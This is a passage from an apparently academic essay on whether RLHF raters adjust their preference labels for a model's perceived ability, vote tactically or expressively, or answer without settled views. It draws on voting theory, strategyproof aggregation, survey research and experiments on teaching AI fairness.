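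People rated hallucinations as less accurate than true answers but still liked them better than refusals, and Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such reactions could teach a model to guess when it should abstain. The warning is fair, but the ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred falsehoods. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5 across true and false answers, with true answers about 0.8 higher than false ones. Hallucinations therefore scored roughly 3.1, just above the middle of the scale, so many participants must have thought they were at least partly right.

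The same experiment contains a rough test of whether signs of weakness affect how people judge a system's other answers. Four refusals in 18 questions give people some reason to doubt a system. Yet participants who saw these refusals were as satisfied with the remaining answers, and thought them as accurate, as participants whose system never refused. Perhaps they judged each answer separately. Or the refusals may not have lowered their opinion of the system, since the groups' overall evaluations, which covered competence and reliability, did not differ significantly. In that case, the experiment can't show whether a lower opinion of the system would change how people judge its answers.

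In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched existing preference datasets for recurring differences between paired responses, then estimated how each difference related to the rater's choice, holding length constant. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses that refused were 31 points less likely to win. Many of them refused unsafe requests, which concerns what a model should do rather than what it can do. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to win.

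One of the LMArena patterns relates more directly to ability. When one response claimed the model could generate images and the other admitted it couldn't, the response that claimed it could was 3 points less likely to win. We might expect raters who cared only about getting a picture to favour that response, so this hints slightly that raters gave some credit for admitting a limit. But the difference is too small to support a conclusion, and a response that makes a false claim may lose simply because no picture appears.

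There is even less evidence on ambitious but flawed answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, where the failure of an ambitious attempt is easiest to see. The hallucinations in Nahar and colleagues' study were wrong answers to simple questions, so raters didn't have to weigh a more ambitious answer against a greater chance of failure. They face that choice when one response is a long program with a bug and the other is a short program that works but does only half of what was asked. Raters who choose the short program may doubt that the model can write long ones, or they may only have noticed the bug.

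### From cars and dogs to chat models

Nothing in the driving study suggests that its effect is limited to cars. People who have watched any system fail might reasonably want it to attempt less. But the experiment made the car's ability unusually easy to think about. Participants in two of the groups had just watched a video about the car's driving, and the clips they compared naturally led them to think about what the car would do next.

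When raters judge finished chat responses, their opinion of the model affects their choices mainly if they doubt its reliability. Neither the driving study nor the dog study isolated the effect of that doubt. The two studies make it plausible that raters adjust some chat labels to what they think the model can do, but we can't estimate how many from them.

The driving study is a better guide to labels on long agent tasks, where raters may have to judge unfinished work. If raters' beliefs about a language model's ability affect their labels at all, researchers should expect to find the effect on these tasks first.

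A small effect could still matter in ordinary chat training if many raters shared it. Suppose 60% of raters choose the ambitious response when they trust the model and 50% choose it when they doubt it. Only one label in ten changes, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the ambitious response's lead falls from 0.4 points to zero.

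## Do raters choose strategically to steer the model?

A rater who knows that her labels will train a model may choose them for the effect she hopes they'll have, whatever she thinks the model can do. She may want to pull the model toward her own tastes where other raters disagree, as the shop owner did when she marked down a good program to offset raters she thought too generous. Or she may want to teach the model a norm, such as fairness, even if only other people benefit. Researchers have studied the first aim mostly through proofs and the second through experiments with people.

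### Tactical voting

Suppose 100 people vote for one of three candidates, and whoever gets the most votes wins. Adams has 45 supporters, Baker has 40 and Clark has 15. Clark's supporters all prefer Baker to Adams. If everyone votes for their favourite, Adams wins. If Clark's supporters vote for Baker instead, Baker wins by 55 to 45. Voting for an acceptable candidate who can win, instead of a favourite who can't, is called tactical voting.

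Like a tactical voter, a rater who picks the modest response because she doubts the model is settling for what she thinks she can get. But the voter's obstacle is what other people want, so a tactical rater could give up on her favourite response even if she believed the model could write it perfectly.

RLHF leaves room for raters to choose tactically, even though they usually see only two responses at a time. If the model simply gave whichever response in a pair most raters marked, marking the one you like less could only help it win, as in a majority vote between two candidates. But the reward model gives each response one score, and developers then train the model toward whatever scores highest among everything it could write. A label on one pair therefore also changes how both responses compare with all the others.

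Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs and give enough labels, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count and have long known that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under it.

The shop owner's request now has a third response, a link to the database company's help page. Five raters each compare all three pairs. Two like the program best, then the list of steps, then the link. The other three have the opposite order.

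| How the first two raters label | Wins for the program | Wins for the list | Wins for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Marking the list above the program | 2 | 7 | 6 |

If everyone is honest, the link gets the highest score, which is the worst outcome for the first two raters. If those two mark the list above the program, the list gets the highest score instead, which is their second choice. They couldn't do this if the list and the link were the only responses, because they already favour the list over the link and lose by three to two.

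Their false label favours the list over the program, just like the label of a rater who doubts that the model can write programs.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that nobody gains by lying if a separate vote settles each query, and that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches this as raters' choices become more consistent. Their result differs because they describe the trained model as choosing between two options at a time, from the same mix of pairs that the raters labelled. Lying would then hurt the two tactical raters, because the model would write the program less often when choosing between the program and the list. In the five-rater example, the model writes whichever of the three responses scores highest, so they lose nothing by giving up on the program.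 Training that pushes a model hard toward the highest score is closer to this three-way choice.

Even in the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rater whose choices are not fully consistent can gain by exaggerating. If she slightly prefers a response, she might honestly pick it 60% of the time, but picking it every time moves the model further toward her preference. This makes her preference look stronger than it is but doesn't reverse its direction.

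### What one dishonest rater could do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if honesty is always at least as good for a rater as lying, whatever the other raters do. Write J for the reward that a rater can expect from the trained model, judged by her true preferences. The method is strategyproof if, for every rater and every set of labels from the others,

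J(model trained on her honest labels) ≥ J(model trained on her false labels)

An honest rater can still be inconsistent, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives only the probability that she picks each response. A dishonest rater labels as though she had different preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response.

Their simplest example has two raters and two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1. Response B has 0.75 of accuracy and no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total picks A.

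Now the first rater labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes accuracy. A appears to be worth nothing to her, so A's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. Her real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

The first rater already preferred B, so she hardly needs to lie about that pair. Under the formula, she picks B 56% of the time when she is honest and 68% when she lies. She lies more in other comparisons. When two responses are equally accurate and one is warmer, she would pick each half the time if she were honest, but she now favours the colder one.

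Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing methods designed for people who disagree. One maximises average benefit and the other protects the rater who benefits least. With the first method, a single dishonest rater can destroy nearly all of the benefit. Suppose everyone else mildly prefers response A, while one rater would gain slightly from B, which also happens to be full of bullet points that nobody cares about. If she labels as though she wanted bullet points about as strongly as all the others together want A, the method picks B. This is a worst case constructed to show that the weakness exists, and it doesn't establish how often real preference data would let a rater exploit it.

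Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method must in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the benefit that the best model would. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that a voting rule nobody can gain from gaming must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. Suppose there are ten raters and the method follows the first. Her favourite response is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the rest. Her second choice is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of the others, who like it best. The method delivers a total of about 1 when it could have delivered nearly 10. Always choosing between the same two responses is no better, because for some prompts everyone will find both worthless.

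Their proposed remedy slightly weakens the guarantee. It fits a separate set of feature weights to each rater's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. It also allows for estimation error by assuming the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The median makes exaggeration pointless. If five raters put weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on warmth, both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater pretends that her weight is 30, the average rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

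A rater can still gain slightly by lying, because the method estimates her weights from a limited number of labels, but her possible gain shrinks as she gives more of them. The method's shortfall from the best model has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of labels from each. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second, so doubling the raters means collecting four times as many labels from each to keep the second part steady. The guarantee also requires that developers can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers more thorough without making them longer, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

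The worst case may be far from typical. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied another strategyproof method, which picks a rater at random and does what she would want. They simulated it with real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 people. In theory, the method can do terribly when a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes, but in these datasets it lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit.

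Neither remedy would remove raters' doubts about what a model can do. If most raters mark ambitious responses down because they expect the model to fail, the median rater does too. A strategyproof method only removes the incentive to misreport, and these raters already report honestly how they value the responses.

### Evidence from real raters

Nobody appears to have documented paid raters mislabelling responses to outweigh other raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive to do so from voting theory, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no human data. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) assumes that crowd workers misreport whenever it brings them more influence or pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions strategic labelling only as a possibility.

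Such tactics also require a lot of knowledge. The two raters who gave up on the program had to know that it couldn't win and that the link was the response to beat. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Ordinary raters seldom learn how developers will combine their labels, and they don't usually see other raters' labels. They may also see little point in tactics if one label hardly changes the model.

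In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make racist, sexist and anti-Semitic remarks. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Unlike paid raters, these users trained the system by talking to it, not by comparing responses, and no employer had asked them to judge it. The case shows that some people will deliberately train a system badly when they can see the results at once, but it doesn't show that paid raters do.

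### Teaching an AI to split money fairly

There is much better evidence that people change their choices to teach an AI a norm. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find insulting.

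In the first experiment, each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half presented as coming from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants who were told about training rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), while both groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Whether an offer was presented as coming from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

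The trainers gave up a little money to do this. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer could cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them more.

The trainers may also have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves, since they expected to face the AI later with more money at stake. The second experiment tested this with 127 people who trained an AI they would face themselves, 107 who trained one that only other people would face, and 101 controls. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the controls (p < 0.001 in each case) and didn't differ significantly from each other. So the hope of a better offer later can't explain the whole effect, though Treiman and colleagues note that some people may have hoped others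 would return the favour.

The effect was moderate. The reported test statistics imply a gap between trainers and controls on unfair offers of about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in the second. The cause is less clear, because the trainers saw a picture of a webcam every round as a reminder of their role, and the controls never did. Feeling watched may make people insist more on fairness, whether or not a machine is learning from them.

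*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. People again changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again, telling them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate.

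Treiman and colleagues see this as a habit, which means a choice can look strategic after the strategy has lost its purpose. Similarly, a rater who spends weeks marking down flattering answers to teach a model not to flatter might keep doing so in a task where no model is being trained, either from habit or because she has come to dislike flattery.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool said in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the team's university, WashU, that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Perhaps the mention of training just brought out their existing reaction to unfairness. If so, their choices were more expressive than strategic.

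### Were they deliberately teaching?

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this in three experiments by changing what the AI would learn to do. It would learn to respond to proposals that participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who planned to make those proposals could have accepted every unfair offer, which would have earned them money immediately and trained the AI to accept their own unfair offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

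The result is good evidence that trainers weren't calculating how to make the most money, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating. A person who had thought carefully and decided that an AI shouldn't put up with unfair treatment would have rejected the same offers. The experiments equate deliberation with pursuing money, so they can't easily separate someone who acts on impulse from someone who has thought about fairness and values it more than a few cents.

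On either account, the trainers held the AI to a higher standard than the controls did. In the second experiment, they accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair, and the difference seems to come mostly from offers of $4. They taught the norm they wanted, or at least didn't lower it to what seemed achievable. If they had lowered it, we might expect them to accept $4 as a decent step up from $1 or $2, much as the dog trainers praised a bad dog for taking a detour.

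But they had little reason to lower it. Any program can offer half of $10, and nothing in the experiments suggested that fairness would be difficult for the AI. The results therefore show how people train a system they can assume is capable of what they want, but not what they would do if they thought the norm was beyond it. A rater who wants the ambitious program but expects it to fail is in the second situation.

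The trainers were also playing a bargaining game rather than comparing texts. Each choice affected their earnings, and the controls' choices show how people behave when their main concern is their own money. A rater who compares two chatbot responses usually earns the same whichever she marks, and she knows from the start that she is judging a model's output. Telling her that her labels will train a model may change her choices much less, because she probably knows it already. The desire to teach could still affect her labels. For example, she might enjoy a flattering answer but mark it down because she doesn't want the model to flatter people.

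Under the definition that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, this rater isn't misreporting, because her labels match how she wants the trained model to behave. They mislead only a developer who takes them as a record of which answer she enjoyed more. A strategyproof method would not discourage labels like hers, but it would remove most of the incentive to pretend to love bullet points.

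## Does it matter that one label hardly changes the model?

A rater may mark down an ambitious response because she expects the model to botch similar attempts after training. But her label is one of many thousands, and the model would turn out almost the same without it. If she realises this, she may stop weighing consequences and choose whichever answer feels good to endorse. Economists have studied the same problem in elections, where one vote almost never changes the result, and in surveys, where people may doubt that anyone will act on their answers.

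### The low-cost theory of voting

In 1971 the economist Gordon Tullock described a thought experiment about someone who would rather keep $100 than donate it. Her town then votes on whether to tax everyone $100 and give the money to charity. Her yes vote costs her $100 only if it decides the result, but she gets the satisfaction of supporting a good cause either way. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, repeat an older comparison of voters with sports fans, who cheer to show loyalty, not to make their team win.

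Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this idea into the low-cost theory of expressive voting in 1993. A voter backs the noble option when

satisfaction of voting for it > chance of deciding the vote × personal cost if it passes

Suppose the satisfaction is worth $2 to Tullock's voter. She votes yes once her chance of deciding the result falls below 2%. If everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no, her choice depends on the size of the town:

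| Voters | Chance that her vote decides | Expected cost of voting yes | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $100 | No |
| 3 | 50% | $50 | No |
| 101 | 8% | $8 | No |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | $2.50 | No |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | $0.80 | Yes |

If everyone in the largest town thinks as she does, the tax passes even though none of them wants it. The chance that her vote decides the result falls much faster with the number of voters when one side is ahead. If there are 101 voters and each of the others votes yes 60% of the time, the chance is about 1%, so she would vote yes even in a town that size. Tyran and Wagner cite an estimate that one vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election.

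The odds shouldn't change the choice of a voter who cares only about the outcome. Suppose her neighbour gets no satisfaction from the act of voting but values the charity's work at $130. If p is his chance of deciding the vote, a yes is worth 130p − 100p = 30p to him, which is positive however small p is. In a draft of *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) call people like him ethical instrumental voters. They may stay at home if voting is a nuisance, but they don't switch sides as the electorate grows.

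The same arithmetic applies to the shop owner. When she gave the model an even chance of writing a working program, the program was worth 2.5 to her and the list of steps 6. Let p now be the chance that her label decides which of them the model will give her. Marking the list is then worth 3.5p more than marking the program. That difference may be tiny, but it favours the list whenever p is above zero. So a label's small influence is not enough on its own to make her stop adjusting for feasibility.

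She would stop if some other motive favored the other label and didn't shrink along with p. If backing ambitious work gives her satisfaction worth 0.05, she marks the program once 3.5p is less than 0.05, or p is below about 1.4%. Effort can have a similar effect, because working out what a model can do takes time, and if p is small enough, a better-judged label isn't worth that time to her. But she might equally enjoy standing up for caution, and then a smaller p would make her more likely to mark the list.

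### Do people vote more nobly when their votes matter less?

In an ordinary vote, nobody knows exactly how likely they are to decide the result. In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) let voters know their chance by drawing one eligible voter at random and carrying out that person's choice. With ten eligible voters, each knew she had a one in ten chance of deciding the result.

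Their 104 participants made decisions in groups of 4 to 24. One option divided the money roughly evenly and produced the larger total. The other paid the eligible voters more at the expense of people who had no vote. Voting cost a little, and abstaining was free. A voter's chance of deciding the outcome ranged from 9% to 100%, and as it fell, people voted selfishly less often. Among those who voted, the share choosing the fair option rose, as the theory predicts, but stayed below half.

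Jean-Robert Tyran's *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2004) was less favourable to the theory. In classroom experiments, 220 people received about $10 each and voted in groups on donating the money. If the proposal passed, everybody had to donate their $10 in one version, while only those who had voted for it had to in another. Tyran also asked people how many of the others they expected to approve.

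Suppose someone expects 20 of the other 29 people in her group to vote yes, and a majority is enough. If the proposal takes $10 from everyone, her own yes costs her nothing, because she will lose the money anyway. If it takes $10 only from those who vote yes, her yes costs her $10. The low-cost theory therefore predicts more yes votes when everyone has to pay, but Tyran didn't find this. Many people voted expressively, and they were more likely to approve when they expected others to approve too. Tyran concluded that expectations seemed to change the benefit of an expressive vote and not its cost, perhaps because people enjoy being on the winning side.

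An experiment by Moses Shayo and Alon Harel, which Tyran and Wagner describe in their review, comes closer to the position of a rater. Groups of six people voted on how to divide $50, again with a random draw to settle whose vote counted. Four had money at stake, and the other two were observers who could decide the result but gained nothing from it. Among voters with money at stake, 29% chose an equal division when their chance of deciding was 24%, and 40% did when it was 0.01%. The difference was in the predicted direction but significant only at the 10% level. Between 75% and 100% of the observers chose the equal division, and their support didn't change with their chance of deciding.

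Tyran and Wagner count nine laboratory tests of the low-cost theory, three of which Tyran worked on. Two of the nine clearly support the theory, three support it weakly and four don't support it. In one test that supports it, with 418 people, participants voted for donations more often when they thought their votes were unlikely to matter, but also when they thought the charity was important or popular. In one test that doesn't, with 459 people, votes on sharing money equally didn't depend on how likely they were to matter.

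Other experiments haven't settled the matter. *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy* (Wiese and Jong-A-Pin, 2016) used real majority votes and varied the size of the electorate. Participants chose between an equal division of income and an unequal one with a larger total. The study found expressive voting among left-wing voters but not among right-wing voters. In *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu report that larger committees and stricter voting rules raised support for an ethical proposal, which fits the theory.

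Sharing a decision can also make people behave worse. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, asked groups of three to vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. People were more willing to vote to take the money when the rule required more votes. This held even when the researchers counted only votes that would decide the result, so the voters weren't simply leaving the unpleasant choice to others. The effect was weaker when random votes replaced those of the other two members, which suggests people feel less guilty when someone else could have stopped them.

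Many people probably vote expressively, but it is much less certain that they do so more as their influence falls. Feddersen and colleagues found this effect in an experiment that made the odds of affecting the outcome unusually clear. Tyran and Wagner point out that people don't usually think about probabilities when they vote, and raters don't get a figure for their influence either. People may also take less care when little depends on their choice, and a careless vote for the fair option looks like one cast on principle. Careless labels would push the results toward 50%, whereas a shared taste for endorsing one kind of answer could reverse them.

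### When survey answers can count

Economists use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner air, by asking, for example, whether a person would pay $50 a year for it. Critics object that the answers mean little because the questions are hypothetical. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, replaced this objection with a more exact distinction between consequential and inconsequential questions. A question is consequential if the respondent thinks her answer might influence a decision and cares about the outcome. She should then give whatever answer is most likely to get her the result she wants. Otherwise, every answer serves her equally well and economic theory doesn't predict which she will give.

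On this account, a small chance of influence should produce the same answers as a large one, and only a zero chance should change them. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, describe a test of this from 2004. Visitors to a sports card show in Arizona voted on whether everyone in the room should each pay for a piece of sports memorabilia. The share who voted yes didn't depend on the chance that the vote would be binding, as long as that chance was above zero. When it was zero, more people voted yes.

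This doesn't contradict the low-cost theory, which predicts a gradual change only where people enjoy endorsing an option for its own sake. Few people feel noble when they vote to buy sports memorabilia. Without that satisfaction, p multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so its size doesn't affect the choice, and the two theories predict the same thing. A rater may get that enjoyment from endorsing an answer about justice or animal welfare, but little of it from endorsing a database program. If so, her labels should reflect her doubts about the model more on practical work than on moral questions.

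Whether people have a reason to answer truthfully also depends on the format of the question. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, explain that a yes-or-no vote gives them one if the result binds everyone and doesn't affect any other offer they might get. They pooled laboratory votes in which researchers had told each person what a proposal would be worth to her and what it would cost. Of 603 votes, 556 (92%) matched the person's own interest, and many of the mismatches occurred when little money was at stake.

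In one of these laboratory experiments, people knew only a $2 range for what the proposal would be worth, and a die roll after the vote set the exact amount. They mostly voted as if they had compared the average value with the cost, with exceptions mainly when the two were within 50 cents of each other. So people can allow for an uncertain benefit when a vote has consequences, at least if someone gives them the odds. But a rater who wonders whether a model will succeed has to estimate the odds herself.

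A rater chooses between only two responses, but her label also changes how both rank against everything else the model could write, so raters could vote tactically against one another. Other formats create different temptations. In the surveys about new products that Carson and Groves discuss, a respondent who might want the product should say yes, because her answer makes the company more likely to sell it and she can decide later whether to buy.

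The shop owner may be in the same position. Her earlier calculation gave a failed program a value of −5 because it could scramble her records. Suppose she could instead recognise a bad program before running it and then ask for the list of steps at no extra cost. A model that attempts the program would be worth

10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q

to her, which is more than the list's 6 whenever q, the chance that the program works, is above zero. She should mark the program even if she thinks it will probably fail. If an agent will run the program on her records before she can check it, the −5 returns and so does her reason for caution. The same rater with the same doubts could therefore label differently depending on whether she expects to have a chance to refuse.

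Researchers have found it hard to make surveys consequential in practice. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, cite evidence that people's answers depend on whether they believe the survey matters, and that telling them it matters may not convince them. It is also hard to compare people who believe the survey matters with people who doubt it, because the belief may be related to the preference. Someone who badly wants a new park might be more likely to believe that the council will read her answer.

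Believing that an answer matters can also change whose interests it reflects. Zawojska and Krawczyk cite recent work suggesting that people who feel responsible for a policy may set aside their own preferences, for instance because a yes would tax everyone else. Similarly, a rater who would like the ambitious program for herself might choose the list because she worries about users who can't check code. Telling her that her labels matter would then make them a less accurate record of what she wants, though perhaps a better guide to what those users need.

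Zawojska and Krawczyk tried to encourage honest answers without relying on those answers to affect policy. They asked people the most they would pay in extra tax for solar panels in Warsaw's public spaces. For some participants, the researchers also used the answer to match them with others on a second question, and the match affected what they received. Anyone who misstated her view risked being matched with people whose tastes differed from hers. These participants gave significantly higher values than people who answered an ordinary survey. The researchers read this as support for the method, but nobody can check which values were true. The result is still a reason not to assume that answers given without incentives are always too high.

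### How far does one label move a model?

The comparison with elections fits some ways of using labels better than others. Suppose a developer asks three raters about each pair of responses and keeps the majority's choice. One rater's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree. That happens half the time if the other two choose at random, and 18% of the time if each independently picks the program 90% of the time. In both cases, the rater is far more likely to decide the result than a voter in a national election. But that result is only one item among thousands, and it barely changes the model.

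A developer can also fit the reward model to every label separately. Nobody then has to be decisive, because each label moves the scores a little for certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the program's lead over the list is the natural logarithm of the labels for the program divided by the labels for the list. Suppose 60% favour the program, and one rater who had marked the list switches:

| Labels on this comparison | Increase in the program's lead | Program's chance of being chosen |
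|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 points | From 60% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 points | From 60% to 60.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.00008 points | From 60% to 60.002% |

Under a majority rule, the switch would have changed nothing in any of these rows.

Real datasets contain many different pairs, not 50,000 labels on one, and the reward model generalises from each pair to similar ones. How much a label changes the model therefore depends on how many other labels bear on the same question. If thousands of comparisons already show whether raters like ambitious programs, one more hardly changes it. A label on an unusual request, such as moving records out of an obscure old database, could change it much more, because it may be one of the few labels the developer has for that kind of request.

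Later training can make the process more like an election again if it pushes the model hard toward the highest score, because a small change in score then matters only when it alters which response comes first. If a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, a slightly higher score makes a response slightly more likely. To someone who multiplies stakes by probabilities, a guaranteed shift of a tenth of a percentage point matters as much as a one in a thousand chance of a complete change. But a rater could easily dismiss the one in a thousand chance and still take some responsibility for a small effect that she is sure to have.

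### What raters have at stake

Tullock's voter has to pay the tax if it passes. A paid rater usually has much less to lose, because someone else's records are at risk if the model learns to write unreliable programs. Under Carson and Groves's definition, her label could be inconsequential even though it certainly affects the model, because she doesn't care about the result. Economic theory then gives no reason to expect any particular kind of label from her, including one adjusted for what she thinks the model can do.

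But she may care about the people who will use the model. Feddersen and colleagues note in their draft that voting in a large electorate can be worthwhile to an altruist, because the number of people affected offsets the small chance of deciding the outcome. If 50,000 labels share the influence equally and 100 million people use the model, each label's share is equivalent to 2,000 people's experience. The equal shares are a simplification, but a rater who thought this way would have good reason to consider whether the model can deliver what she marks.

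Shayo and Harel's observers are probably the best guide to how such a rater would behave. They had no money at stake, most of them chose what seemed fair, and they didn't change their minds when their influence became tiny. If raters behave similarly, their labels should depend more on what they think is right to reward than on how little each label changes the model. A rater who feels she ought to protect users from failed attempts would keep marking ambitious answers down, while one who feels she ought to encourage good ideas would mark them up, however much she doubted the model's abilities. Treiman and colleagues' participants also taught an AI to be fair when only other people would benefit, though each could expect more influence than one rater among thousands.

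When three raters know they are judging the same pair, each may feel less responsible, as the voters in Feess and colleagues' study apparently did. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes raters less careful about feasibility, or how much influence they think they have. An experiment that varied what happens to the labels could test both.

People who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions have more to lose from a bad label than paid raters do, because they may use the next version of the model. They can also decline to rate. In Feddersen and colleagues' account, as each vote's influence falls, the people who vote are increasingly those who get the most satisfaction from voting. Volunteered ratings could still, therefore, contain more expressive choices than paid ones.

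## How much of a label comes from the task, the instructions and the pay?

A paid rater may have no stake in the trained model and no opinion about the two responses, but she still has to mark one of them. Survey researchers have studied this situation for decades. A label that comes from haste, the employer's instructions or fear of losing work can look the same as one that comes from doubt about the model.

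### Answering without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones so poorly that many seemed to be answering at random. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later suggested that people give such answers, or non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results a lot, and raters have no such option when a labelling screen doesn't let them choose a tie.

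Suppose 40% of raters have a firm view about a pair of responses and the other 60% choose between them at random. If everyone labels the pair twice, about 70% will give the same label both times, because the firm 40% will repeat their label and so will about half of the rest. A fairly high repeat rate therefore doesn't show that most raters have a view.

Krosnick also argued that people often satisfice, meaning they settle for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. They do this more when a question is hard and they have little reason to care. Checking whether a long program works is hard, so a hurried rater might pick the shop owner's list of steps because she can see at a glance that it makes sense.

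Picking whichever response is quicker to check can distort the labels more than choosing at random. Suppose the 40% of raters with firm views favour the program by four to one. If the others choose at random, the program still gets a majority, with 62% of the labels. If the others all pick the list because it is quicker to check, the program gets 32%, and a reward model fitted to these labels learns to score the list higher. A developer could easily mistake this result for widespread doubt among raters about the model's ability to program. Showing the responses in random order cancels a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not this one, because the list is quicker to check in either position.

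Other raters do think about the question but have no ready-made answer. Paul Slovic, another psychologist, argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

Something similar happens with chatbot responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Each student judged the same pairs twice, once by choosing between the responses and once by scoring each response from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a student's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Two students using the same format agreed about as often, 54% of the time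 for scores and 59% for choices.

Outright reversals were much rarer. In most of the mismatches, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other, and counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 60% to 88%. But which pairs were difficult also depended on the format. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused serious disagreement between students in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student may have judged different things in the two formats.

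Beliefs about a model's abilities can also shape a constructed preference. If the shop owner has just read about a company that lost its records, she may base her preference on the risk of failure. A day later she may think mainly of the hours a program would save. Each label would reflect what she thought at the time, but a developer couldn't tell from either one what she will think next week.

Raters with stable views can also interpret the same question differently. "Better" is at least as vague as "helpful", which Ghafouri and colleagues point out may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

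### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels and ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (such as a score from someone who misread the task) and genuine preferences. To tell them apart, they would repeat items later, reword them, swap the order of the responses and check whether a rater's judgments on related items are consistent.

In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The check over time found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap in these cases was 35 points.

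| Kind of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello", which one person scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

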